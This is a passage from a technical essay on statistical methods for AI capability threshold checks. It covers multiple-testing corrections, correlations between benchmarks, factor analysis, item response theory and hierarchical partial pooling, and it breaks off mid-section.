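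Permutation methods, which shuffle the scores, have an advantage with small samples. *Resampling-based multi-resolution false discovery exceedance control* (2025) notes that they can give exact guarantees with finite data, while bootstrap guarantees are only approximate and improve as the data grow. But the bootstrap needs no restriction on how the tests depend on each other. *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums* (2012) proves that the error rate of a stepwise bootstrap test of many averages gets arbitrarily close to the intended rate in large samples, even when there are far more hypotheses than observations. Checking a model against a fixed threshold usually requires the bootstrap, because the threshold has no scores to swap with the model's.

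Resampling measures only the dependence that comes from whatever is resampled. If nine benchmarks have no tasks in common, the evaluator resamples each separately, so the simulated errors are independent and the cut-off is about 2.53. A grader that is too generous on all nine adds the same amount to the original and resampled scores, so its effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. To include that effect, the evaluator would need results from several graders and would have to resample those too. The same is true of scaffolds. An ordinary bootstrap over tasks therefore leaves out the dependence that matters most across cybersecurity, biology and AI research.

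### Simulations of AI evaluations

Arawjo's simulations for evalstats, a software package for analysing evaluations, are the best evidence on how these methods perform with AI data. Each simulation compared every pair among 3, 5, 10 or 20 systems on the same items. Twenty systems give 190 comparisons, which are strongly dependent because they reuse items and scores. Power here means the share of simulations in which the best system differed significantly from all the others.

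| Method | Error rate, pass/fail scores | Error rate, continuous scores | Power, pass/fail scores | Power, continuous scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 3.1% | 21.0% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 3.1% | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 3.1% | 22.8% | 41.6% |
| Maximum statistic, one step | 3.5% | 4.0% | 21.9% | 40.4% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 4.0% | 22.8% | 41.5% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 4.9% | 22.9% | 41.6% |

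Ratings on a five-point scale gave similar results. Bonferroni's rule becomes stricter as comparisons multiply, and for continuous scores its error rate fell from 4.2% with three systems to 2.3% with twenty. But Romano–Wolf gained only about two points of power over Bonferroni and one over Holm. A single-step correction that used the dependence gained about as much power as Holm's stepwise correction, which ignores it.

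Some of the gap between 2.3% and 5% comes from having few pass/fail items, not from dependence. A single test on a few pass/fail results is overcautious even without a multiplicity correction, because so few outcomes are possible. Bonferroni's error rate was 0.2% with 15 pass/fail items and 3.8% with 1,000. The figures for 1,000 items therefore better reflect the effect of dependence alone. With that many items, Bonferroni's error rates were 3.6% to 3.9% across the three kinds of score, and Romano–Wolf's were 4.8% to 4.9%.

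Shaffer's procedure matched Romano–Wolf's power without resampling. It uses the fact that the results of pairwise comparisons constrain each other. If system A equals B and B equals C, then A must equal C, so it is impossible for exactly two of the three equalities to be true. Once the first difference is established, at most one equality can still hold, so the next p-value can be compared with α instead of Holm's α/2. When the tests are threshold checks on different benchmarks, a model can cross any combination of thresholds, so Shaffer's procedure is the same as Holm's.

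Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for evaluations with at least 30 items and Shaffer's procedure for smaller ones. On real benchmark data with ten items, Romano–Wolf's error rate was 7.8%. Shaffer's procedure is also safer at any sample size if any system has fewer than five passes or fewer than five failures. Westfall–Young had slightly better average error rates, but it was far slower, and its error rate reached 6.9% on pass/fail data with 50 items.

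That exception matters for tests of dangerous capabilities, which can have few tasks and few successes. On Anthropic's test of evading gene-synthesis screening, Mythos 5.1 succeeded with one pathogen out of ten. About 35% of bootstrap samples from those ten results would contain no successes, so the bootstrap would estimate the size of the error poorly.

Arawjo's advice for confidence intervals is even more conservative. For fewer than 100 items, Šidák's simple correction worked better in simulations than bootstrapping the maximum. Its average coverage (the share of simulations in which all the intervals contained their true values) never fell below 95% for any type of score or sample size. Coverage for the bootstrapped maximum was 3.3% in its worst setting, which used pass/fail data.

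### The effective number of tests

Geneticists test many genetic markers for a link with a disease, and neighbouring markers tend to be inherited together, so the tests partly repeat one another. As a shortcut, they often divide α by the *effective number of tests*, an estimate of how many independent tests would be equivalent, instead of by m. *Association of the IL-10 Gene Family Locus on Chromosome 1*, a study of juvenile arthritis, counted 53 markers as 30.9 independent tests, which raises the significance level for each marker from 0.0009 to 0.0016.

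The study used Nyholt's method, which starts from the matrix of correlations between the markers. The matrix has m eigenvalues, which describe how much of the combined variation lies along each of m uncorrelated directions. As *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* sets out, the effective number is

$$m_{\text{eff}} = 1 + (m-1)\left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}(\lambda)}{m}\right)$$

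where Var(λ) is the variance of the eigenvalues. Uncorrelated tests have eigenvalues that all equal 1, so the variance is zero and the effective number is m. If all pairs have the same correlation ρ, one eigenvalue is 1 + (m − 1)ρ and the others are 1 − ρ. Their mean is 1 and their variance is mρ², so the formula becomes

$$m_{\text{eff}} = 1 + (m-1)(1-\rho^2)$$

With nine tests and a correlation of 0.73, the effective number of tests is 1 + 8 × (1 − 0.73²), or about 4.7. Dividing 0.05 by this number gives a significance level of 0.0106 per test and a cut-off of 2.31, close to the exact value of 2.27.

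Nyholt's formula is a rule of thumb, with no proof comparable to the union bound. A rival formula by Li and Ji adds up the fractional parts of the eigenvalues, plus 1 for each eigenvalue of at least 1. For nine tests with a pairwise correlation of 0.5, Nyholt's formula gives 7 effective tests and Li and Ji's gives 5. Dividing the 5% significance level by 5, so that each test is run at 1%, leads to a family-wise error rate of 6.2%, above the intended 5%. An evaluator who knows the correlation well enough to use either formula could calculate the exact cut-off instead.

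For AI benchmarks, the greater danger is using the wrong correlation. Suppose the 0.73 describes how benchmark scores vary together across models, mostly because some models are more able than others. Putting it into the formula would treat a correlation of abilities as a correlation of errors. If the nine errors are in fact independent, a significance level of 0.0106 per check gives a family-wise error rate of

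$$1 - (1 - 0.0106)^9 = 9.1\%$$

This is almost twice the intended rate. If abilities were perfectly correlated, the formula would reduce nine checks to one and remove the correction.

Geneticists can use correlations between markers because they measure all the markers on the same people. An unusual sample of people affects the tests of neighbouring markers together, so the errors in those tests are correlated too. In a threshold check on one AI model, the sample consists of tasks and runs, not the other models on a leaderboard.

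Even with the mistaken calculation, the first cyber benchmark in the invented example would still not pass, because its result of 2.0 is below the cut-off of 2.31. To pass, it would need an effective number of tests below 2.2, which requires a correlation above 0.92 by Nyholt's formula. The exact calculation requires a correlation of about 0.93. In either case, the correlation would have to be between errors.

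## How strongly AI benchmarks are correlated

Epoch AI measured the correlation of 0.73 used in the last calculation by comparing how AI models rank on pairs of benchmarks. Like any correlation across models, it does not justify relaxing a multiplicity correction, but it does matter for a hierarchical model. Estimates of how closely benchmarks agree vary a lot and depend heavily on which models and benchmarks the researchers included.

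### Comparing two rankings

The simplest method is to rank the same models on two benchmarks and see how well the orders match. For n models with no ties, *Spearman's rank correlation* is

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Epoch AI uses ranks because progress on a benchmark isn't linear. As scores approach the maximum, the gaps between the best models shrink, but their order can still mean something.

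Epoch limited its analysis to benchmarks in which every pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in its summary but 15 in its account of the analysis, where it also swaps the 0.68 and the 0.79, apparently by mistake.) The categories are maths, coding, reasoning and "other", so the small drop from 0.79 to 0.68 comes from comparisons such as maths with coding, which probably have more in common with each other than either has with virology.

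With only five models, a single swap in the rankings can change the correlation a lot. If two benchmarks rank the models identically, swapping two neighbours on one benchmark lowers the Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.9, while swapping the first and last models instead lowers it to −0.6.

### One dimension for many benchmarks

Fifteen benchmarks have 105 pairs, so researchers look for a few underlying quantities that account for most of the correlations. *Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models. The analyst usually rescales each benchmark to a standard deviation of 1, which gives K benchmarks a total variance of K. The variance of the best weighted sum, the *first component*, is then the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the total is

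$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

For five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73, the first principal component explains 78% of the variance. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, it would still explain 20%, and more in a small sample, where some scores correlate by chance. Researchers therefore use *parallel analysis*, which compares the components with those from random data of the same shape.

*Factor analysis* begins with an assumption about where the scores come from. In the version with one factor, the rescaled score of model i on benchmark k is

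$$z_{ik} = \lambda_k f_i + u_{ik}$$

Here f is the model's general ability, λ is the benchmark's *loading* on it, and u is everything particular to that benchmark, including noise. If the u's are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Principal components mix shared and unshared variation, while factor analysis is meant to separate them.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 AI models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Burnell and colleagues needed three factors to explain 82% of the variance, and interpreted these as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The factors correlated with each other at 0.22 to 0.51, and the factor model fitted poorly, as expected with so few AI models. A 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac covered 591 models and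 12 benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

Several other studies with different aims also found one large dimension. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks merely measure general capability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapted psychological tests for AI and analysed existing benchmarks for comparison. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examined whether the general factor changes over time. Greg Burnham's essay for Epoch AI, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, looked at what remains when the general factor is removed.

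| Source | Models | Benchmarks | Variance on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models | 12 | 71% |
| Epoch AI (Burnham) | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |

The lowest figure comes from the most varied set of benchmarks, which includes tests of video understanding and computer use. If Burnham rescaled the scores in the usual way, a share of one half means the average correlation was under 0.5, well below Epoch's 0.73. Even this may overstate the correlation, because many models had missing scores and Burnham filled each gap using the five most similar models. This makes a model's missing scores resemble those of models with similar scores on other benchmarks, which tends to strengthen any general factor.

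Burnham's second component was only borderline statistically significant. It weighted agentic tests positively, and vision tests and very hard maths negatively. A colleague recognised the pattern as "Claude", and the five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's while the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so Burnham named it "Claudiness". He thinks it reflects Anthropic's focus on agentic coding.

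Krakauer also found groups of benchmarks beneath the general factor, but part of that result follows from the calculation itself. After the first component was subtracted from every score, the ten correlations between the remainders averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remainders must add up to nearly zero, and a model above its expected score on one benchmark must be below it on others. With five equally variable remainders, this alone forces an average correlation of −0.25. Despite this, competition maths and graduate-level science questions kept a positive correlation of 0.59, and school maths and short coding problems kept one of 0.53.

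The general factor may largely measure model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied factor analysis to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download, and found a dominant factor that seemed to stand in for the number of parameters. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and scores depend on those capabilities and measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new model fitted better by measures that penalise complexity. It also predicted results on unseen tasks better than methods based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a language model's performance to its size.

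Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, kept the general factor but reached a similar view of its origin. They analysed more than 4,000 entries on the same leaderboard and preferred a structure in which each answer depends on general ability and on a second ability specific to the benchmark. General ability rose steeply and consistently with model size. Of the six benchmark-specific abilities, only the one for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, rose much. Benchmarks will correlate strongly if large models beat small ones at everything, but that correlation is little help to an evaluator whose models are all large.

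### Ability and difficulty on one scale

An average score treats every question alike, and it isn't comparable between models that took different tests. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates the models and the questions together. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that model m passes question j is

$$P_{mj} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_m - b_j)}}$$

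where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its *discrimination*, which is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it passes 88% of the time when the discrimination is 2, but only 62% of the time when the discrimination is 0.5.

A threshold check concerns a model's expected score, not this θ. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with the same accuracy can receive different values of θ if they fail questions with different discriminations. An evaluator with a threshold of 0.80 would need to convert θ to an expected score by averaging the pass probabilities over the kinds of question the benchmark is meant to represent.

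The *Epoch Capabilities Index* applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability. It uses models tested on several benchmarks to estimate which benchmarks are harder. Suppose those models average 90% on one benchmark and 40% on another. A new model that scores 60% on the second should then get a higher index than an old model that scored 60% on the first, even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with its component benchmarks, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. Some agreement is guaranteed because the index is calculated from those benchmarks' scores. Epoch publishes separate indexes for software engineering and maths, but not for cybersecurity or biology.

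Item response theory can also reveal that a set of benchmarks doesn't measure a single ability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 2026) collected answers from 192 models to more than 5,000 questions on eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained only 47% of the variance and fit the data poorly. Three factors explained 77%: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and avoiding harm that depends on context. The correlation between strictness and truthfulness was only 0.01.

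Two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, had a correlation of 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering requests that only look harmful, were between −0.67 and −0.77. A model that refuses nearly everything does well on the first two and badly on the third. These tests mostly measure what a model is willing to do, so they don't contradict the strong correlations between capability benchmarks. But they are a reason not to assume that every collection of AI tests has one dominant factor.

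Fitting such models to AI data is harder than fitting them to exam results, because AI data has thousands of questions and few test-takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked their method by splitting the AI models into two halves and fitting each half separately. Without extra assumptions, the 25 HarmBench questions that discriminated best in one half kept 38% of their discrimination in the other. Adding prior distributions, which pull extreme estimates towards typical values, raised that figure to 76%.

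In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested four estimation methods from recent studies on 18,000 combinations of simulated conditions based on six popular benchmarks. Classical methods could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and question-level estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a normal distribution. Both conditions apply to frontier models, which are few and tend to cluster by developer and generation.

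### How far to trust 0.73

A single correlation from five models is nearly worthless. To get an approximate 95% interval, statisticians transform r into

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). They add and subtract 1.96 standard errors and then transform back. For a correlation of 0.73 among five models, the interval runs from −0.43 to 0.98, so the two benchmarks could be almost interchangeable or could rank models in roughly opposite orders. With thirty models it runs from 0.50 to 0.86.

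Epoch's median summarises more than a hundred pairs, so it is more reliable than the correlation for any one pair. But the same models appear in many pairs, so the gain in reliability is smaller than it would be if the pairs were independent. Large data sets have a related problem. Hardy and colleagues note that many leaderboard entries are modified copies or mergers of a small number of base models, so 4,000 entries contain much less information than 4,000 independent models would.

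One striking exception in Krakauer's data is weak evidence. HumanEval, a coding test, had a correlation of only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, and Krakauer suggests that coding and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. But the pair may have had few models in common, because Krakauer required at least five models per pair and had scores for only 42% of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. If the pair had only five models, the formula would give an interval from −0.87 to 0.89.

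Even a precise correlation depends on the range of models. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability, which varies across models with standard deviation s, and a part specific to the benchmark, with standard deviation u. The correlation between any two benchmarks is then

$$r = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + u^2}$$

A correlation of 0.73 means that s is about 1.6 times u. If a researcher picks models whose general ability varies half as much, the correlation drops to 0.40. If it varies twice as much, the correlation rises to 0.92. In both cases, the benchmarks and the size of a typical model's departure from its general level stay the same.

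A wider range of release dates strengthens the correlations between benchmarks. Epoch gives the example of METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can complete. The results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those on other benchmarks.

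Krakauer estimated how much release dates matter by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing the residuals. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. Removing the trend reduced the first component's share from 90% to 77% and left an average correlation of 0.71 among the five benchmarks. (Krakauer compares this with 0.82 before the adjustment, but a 90% share with nearly equal weights implies about 0.87.) The benchmarks are therefore still substantially correlated among models of the same age, though these models differ in size, and a large model will usually beat a small one from the same month on every test.

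Krakauer analysed a set of four benchmarks separately in three periods. The first component explained 92% of the variance among the eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among the seven from the next six months, and 64% among the four after that. With four models there are at most three components, so the first must explain at least 33%. Krakauer interprets the decline as models becoming more specialised, but a narrower range of general ability in the later periods would also have produced a decline.

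Noise works in the opposite direction from a wide range of dates. Sampling error adds variation that benchmarks don't share, so the correlation between scores is lower than the correlation between abilities. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out a correction more than a century ago:

$$r_{\text{abilities}} = \frac{r_{\text{scores}}}{\sqrt{R_1 R_2}}$$

Each R is a benchmark's *reliability*, the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between models. For example, two benchmarks might each have 100 tasks and a standard error of 0.04. If the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 0.15, each benchmark's reliability is 0.15²/(0.15² + 0.04²) = 0.93, and correcting for noise raises an observed correlation of 0.73 to 0.78. If the standard deviation is only 0.04, as it might be among rival frontier models, the reliability is 0.50. Abilities with the same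 correlation of 0.78 would produce scores with a correlation of only 0.39.

The correction assumes that errors on the two benchmarks are independent. If they aren't, it also enlarges the part of the correlation that comes from shared error. A poor estimate of reliability distorts the corrected correlation too, and can push it above 1.

A hierarchical model of one AI model's results uses an estimate of how far abilities typically depart from their common level, not the correlation itself, and the same departures can go with a correlation of 0.40 or 0.92. Prediction errors are a better guide to the size of these departures. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) took 38 models and predicted the newer ones' scores on each of six benchmarks. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points when they used the first component of the other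 five benchmarks, and 14.6 points when they used only the release date. Results on other benchmarks are clearly informative, but an error of 6.8 points is larger than the standard error of 4 points in the 100-task example, and it could easily determine which side of a threshold a nearby model is placed on.

### Cybersecurity, biology and AI research

The benchmarks in these studies mostly test maths, coding, science and general knowledge. There is little evidence on how strongly benchmarks are correlated when they test the abilities that developers set thresholds on.

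The most relevant figures come from Ren and colleagues, who used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. They correlated each part with a general capability score from 12 ordinary benchmarks and found correlations of 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. They report these as negative because they scored the tests for safety, so more hazardous knowledge meant a lower score. They did not report how biology correlates with cybersecurity. If general capability were the only link between the two, their correlation would be roughly 0.75, the product of their correlations with the capability score.

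The 26 chat models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger, and such a wide range of ability raises the correlations. The questions also test knowledge, while the most worrying thresholds concern long practical tasks such as breaking into a defended network.

Knowledge and practical skill may not be correlated. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports that models scored 70% to 89% on knowledge of cybersecurity and 20% to 50% on carrying out attacks and defences. This difference in average scores can't establish that the two are separate abilities, because the practical tasks may be harder while the same models lead on both. Researchers would need to correlate the two sets of scores across models to find out.

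Correlations between benchmarks also depend on how hard the tasks are. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that more capable models generally posed more risk in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, but only above a certain level of general capability. Below that level, models solve too little for differences between them to show. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) states a general rule from research on human intelligence, that tests correlate only when their difficulty produces enough variation among the people taking them. A dangerous-capability test that almost every model fails would therefore correlate little with anything, but might correlate strongly within a year as models improve.

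There is even less evidence on AI research. Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, using one simple scaffold. For RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, they had METR's scores for eight models. They forecast both from ratings of how much people like a model's answers in conversation, which assumes, without testing, that one general ability drives both. Their data could give a correlation between hacking and AI research from at most eight models. With eight, a correlation of 0.73 would have an interval from 0.05 to 0.95.

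None of these studies correlates difficult tests in all three domains across current frontier models. Developers and evaluators have more of the necessary data than they publish, such as the 212 benchmark scores that METR received for Claude Mythos 5.1. An evaluator could learn far more from scores like these for twenty or thirty recent models, all run with the same scaffolds, than from the public leaderboards.

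### Deep and contingent explanations

More data of this kind would still not explain why the correlations exist. Burnham describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability, which improves everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. The abilities rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

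Benchmark data look much the same in both worlds unless a developer trains a model heavily in one domain. Suppose that hacking and biology have had a correlation of 0.7 across past models, and that a developer raises a model's hacking ability by two standard deviations through specialised training. Extrapolating from past models would give a rise of 1.4 standard deviations in biology. In the deep world, the training could only have worked by raising the general ability, so biology should also rise by about 2. In the contingent world, biology should not change.

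Now suppose that an evaluator sees a very high hacking score and ordinary biology scores from this model. In the deep world, this is a reason to suspect that luck or a fault in the test raised the hacking score. In the contingent world, it is exactly what the training should have produced, and the biology scores are almost no evidence against it. The correlation of 0.7 was an accurate description of past models in both worlds. It came from developers who spread their effort across many skills, and it may not hold for one who doesn't. (The jump in hacking ability with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 makes this more than a theoretical worry.)

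Burnham finds examples of both worlds in the history of AI. AlphaGo was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict text from the web and overtook specialised systems at many language tasks. Burnham counts the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Burnham thinks the money developers spend on training data for particular industries is stronger evidence. They would have less reason to buy it if training in one area reliably improved all the others, though they might still buy it and get broad improvements from it.

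Hardy and colleagues found a pattern on the Open LLM Leaderboard that also gives some support to the contingent view. Models tuned to follow instructions scored much higher on the ability specific to an instruction-following benchmark. They tended to score lower on the ability specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, though this result was less consistent. The models compared also differ in other ways, and most are small by current standards.

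To tell the worlds apart, Burnham suggests checking whether general capability correlates with a benchmark of something unusual that models can't have seen in training. The tests of Haznitrama and colleagues come fairly close to this, and their results are mixed. Across ten models, the combined score on their psychological tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. One component, a set of visual puzzles that humans find fairly easy, had a correlation of 0.09, but with at most ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. It is also hard to be sure which tests count as unusual, because nobody outside the companies knows what the models saw in training.

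A developer could take two copies of one model, give only one of them extra training in hacking, and test both in biology and AI research. This would directly measure how far improvement in one dangerous capability spreads to the others, without relying on differences among past models.

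## Partial pooling step by step

In a hierarchical model, *partial pooling* moves an unusual score towards the rest. How far it moves depends on how much abilities differ compared with how much sampling error shifts a score. The arithmetic is short, but nine scores are weak evidence of how much abilities differ.

### Between two extremes

Gelman and colleagues present partial pooling as a compromise between two simpler methods. In the invented example, where every score is in standard errors above or below its threshold, the three methods work like this:

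- *No pooling* estimates each ability from its own score. The first cyber benchmark has a score of 2.0, so the estimate is 2.0. With a flat prior, the probability that the ability is above the threshold is 0.98.
- *Complete pooling* assumes that the model is equally far from all nine thresholds, and estimates that one distance from all the scores. The estimate is −1.0 with a standard error of 0.33, and the probability of a crossing is 0.001.
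- *Partial pooling* assumes that the abilities differ but come from a common distribution. Each estimate then lies between the benchmark's own score and the centre of the group.

Complete pooling attributes the whole gap of 3 standard errors between the cyber score and the group mean to chance. Using no pooling means ignoring eight other results from the same model. Few people would defend either assumption about AI benchmarks, so the practical problem is deciding how much to pool.

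### The shrinkage weight

The usual model has two levels:

$$X_k \sim N(\theta_k, \sigma^2), \qquad \theta_k \sim N(\mu, \tau^2)$$

At the lower level, the score X on benchmark k varies around the ability θ with standard error σ. At the upper level, the abilities vary around a common centre μ with standard deviation τ, the *between-benchmark spread*.

Suppose for now that the analyst knows μ and τ. There are then two sources of information about an ability: the score, which has variance σ², and the centre of the group, which misses the ability by an amount with variance τ². The best combination weights each by the inverse of its variance, which gives the score a weight of

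$$w = \frac{1/\sigma^2}{1/\sigma^2 + 1/\tau^2} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

The posterior distribution of the ability is normal, with

$$\text{mean} = \mu + w\,(X_k - \mu), \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sigma\sqrt{w}$$

The movement from the score towards the centre is called *shrinkage*. If the spread equals the standard error, the estimate moves halfway to the centre. A spread of zero gives complete pooling, and a very large spread gives no pooling.

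For the nine benchmarks, the calculation has five steps:

1. Estimate the centre by the mean of the scores, −1.0.
2. Estimate the spread. The variance of the scores is 1.67. Sampling error accounts for 1 of this, which leaves a τ² of about 0.67 and a τ of 0.82.
3. Calculate the weight, 0.67/1.67 = 0.40.
4. Shrink the score. The first cyber benchmark is 3.0 above the centre, so the estimate is −1.0 + 0.40 × 3.0 = 0.2.
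5. Find the probability of a crossing. The posterior standard deviation is √0.40 = 0.63, so the estimate is 0.32 standard deviations above the threshold, and the probability is 0.62.

The evidence for a crossing has gone from strong to barely better than even. The second cyber benchmark's score of −0.4 also moves towards the centre, which lowers its probability of a crossing from 0.34 to 0.11. Treating the centre as known makes little difference. With nine scores, the centre has a standard error of about 0.4, and allowing for this still gives the first benchmark a probability of 0.62.

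Shrinkage also depends on how much data is behind a score. Gelman and colleagues refitted their model of the programme for premature babies after cutting one site from 138 children to 30, and again after expanding it to 300. The model pulls a site's estimate further towards the others when the site's own result is less certain. In the benchmark example, four times as many cyber tasks would halve that benchmark's standard error. If the score stayed the same distance above the threshold and τ remained 0.82, the score's weight would rise to 0.73, the estimate to 1.2 and the probability to 0.997. An evaluator who doubts a shrunken estimate can therefore run more tasks, though this reduces only the error that comes from tasks.

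### Nine scores barely determine the spread

The value of 0.82 for τ came from a single subtraction, and other values fit the scores almost as well. The last column of this table shows how probable the nine scores would be at each value of τ, relative to the best-fitting value.

| Spread τ | Weight on the score | Estimate for the first cyber benchmark | Probability that it is above the threshold | Relative likelihood of the scores |
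|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.4 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.4 | 0.94 | 0.18 |

Spreads of 0.5 and 1 fit the scores about equally well, but the probability of a crossing is 0.19 for a spread of 0.5 and 0.76 for a spread of 1. A 95% interval for τ runs from 0 to about 2.3, which corresponds to crossing probabilities from 0 to 0.95. If all nine distances were identical, sampling error would still make the scores vary this much about 10% of the time.

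Worse, almost all the evidence for any spread comes from the disputed score of 2.0. The other eight scores have a variance of 0.46, less than sampling error alone would normally produce. An analyst who estimated τ from those eight would get zero and dismiss the cyber result completely.

A full Bayesian analysis gives τ a prior and averages over the plausible values instead of choosing one. With so few scores, the prior matters a lot. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, tested this on data about the effects of coaching for a university entrance test at eight schools. A uniform prior on τ worked well. But a prior that software manuals had recommended as uninformative (an inverse-gamma with both parameters set to 0.001) concentrated τ near zero and shrank the schools' results too much. The data couldn't prevent this because they can never rule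 out a spread of zero in such a model.

With only the first three schools, the uniform prior failed too. It left a long tail of unrealistically large spreads, so the estimates were shrunk too little. Gelman replaced it with a half-Cauchy prior, which is highest at zero and falls off slowly, and set its scale a little above the spread that seemed likely. Each domain in the invented example has three benchmarks, so an analyst who pooled only within cybersecurity would have the same problem.

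The recommended priors have since changed. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, recommends a half-normal prior with scale 1, the positive half of a standard normal distribution. In the benchmark example, with τ measured in standard errors, this prior gives a probability of 0.44 that the model has crossed the first cyber threshold, while a uniform prior gives 0.57. Both priors are reasonable, but only the uniform prior makes a crossing more likely than not.

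An informative prior can by itself determine whether an analysis finds a difference between two models. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared two simulated models on three tasks. Model B was truly better on the first task, where it answered 115 of 200 questions correctly against A's 100, and the two had equal scores on the much larger second and third tasks. Resampling the data gave a 95% interval for the average difference that included zero, while a hierarchical model gave one that excluded zero, correctly indicating that B was better.

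However, the prior in that example carried as much weight as about 4,000 questions per task, and it gave B an expected accuracy of 52.5% against 50% for A. That prior alone would have favoured B with 95% confidence before either model answered a question. Longjohn and colleagues use a much weaker prior for their real data, and the simulation mainly shows how easily a prior can determine the conclusion. An evaluator who expects a new model to be safe could similarly choose a prior strong enough to put it on the safe side of a threshold before any testing.

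### Choosing the group

Partial pooling treats the abilities in a group as *exchangeable*, meaning that the analyst knew nothing beforehand that would distinguish them. An analyst who expected the model to be strongest in cybersecurity therefore shouldn't pool all nine benchmarks towards one centre.

One alternative is to pool the cyber benchmarks separately. Their mean is 0.2, and with the same τ of 0.82 the estimate for the first benchmark becomes 0.2 + 0.40 × 1.8 = 0.9. The probability of a crossing rises from 0.62 to 0.93. The 0.93 overstates the certainty because it treats the centre as known, when it is estimated from only three scores, including the disputed 2.0 (the other two average −0.7). Allowing for uncertainty about the centre lowers the probability to 0.88.

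A *nested* model avoids the choice between one group and three by giving each domain its own centre. It draws the three centres from a common distribution, and each domain's benchmarks from a distribution around that domain's centre. Subtracting the sampling error as before gives a variance of 0.75 between domains and 0.10 between benchmarks in the same domain. The model then estimates the cyber centre at −0.2 and the first benchmark's ability at 0.0, with a probability of 0.51.

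This is lower than the 0.62 from a single group, even though the nested model estimates cybersecurity to be the strongest domain. Benchmarks within biology and within AI research have similar scores, so the model estimates that benchmarks in the same domain are nearly interchangeable and attributes most of the gap between the first cyber benchmark and the other two to luck. But the between-domain and within-domain variances rest on only three domains and six within-domain differences, so they are even less certain than the single spread.

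Analysts can pool at several levels, and each makes a different assumption:

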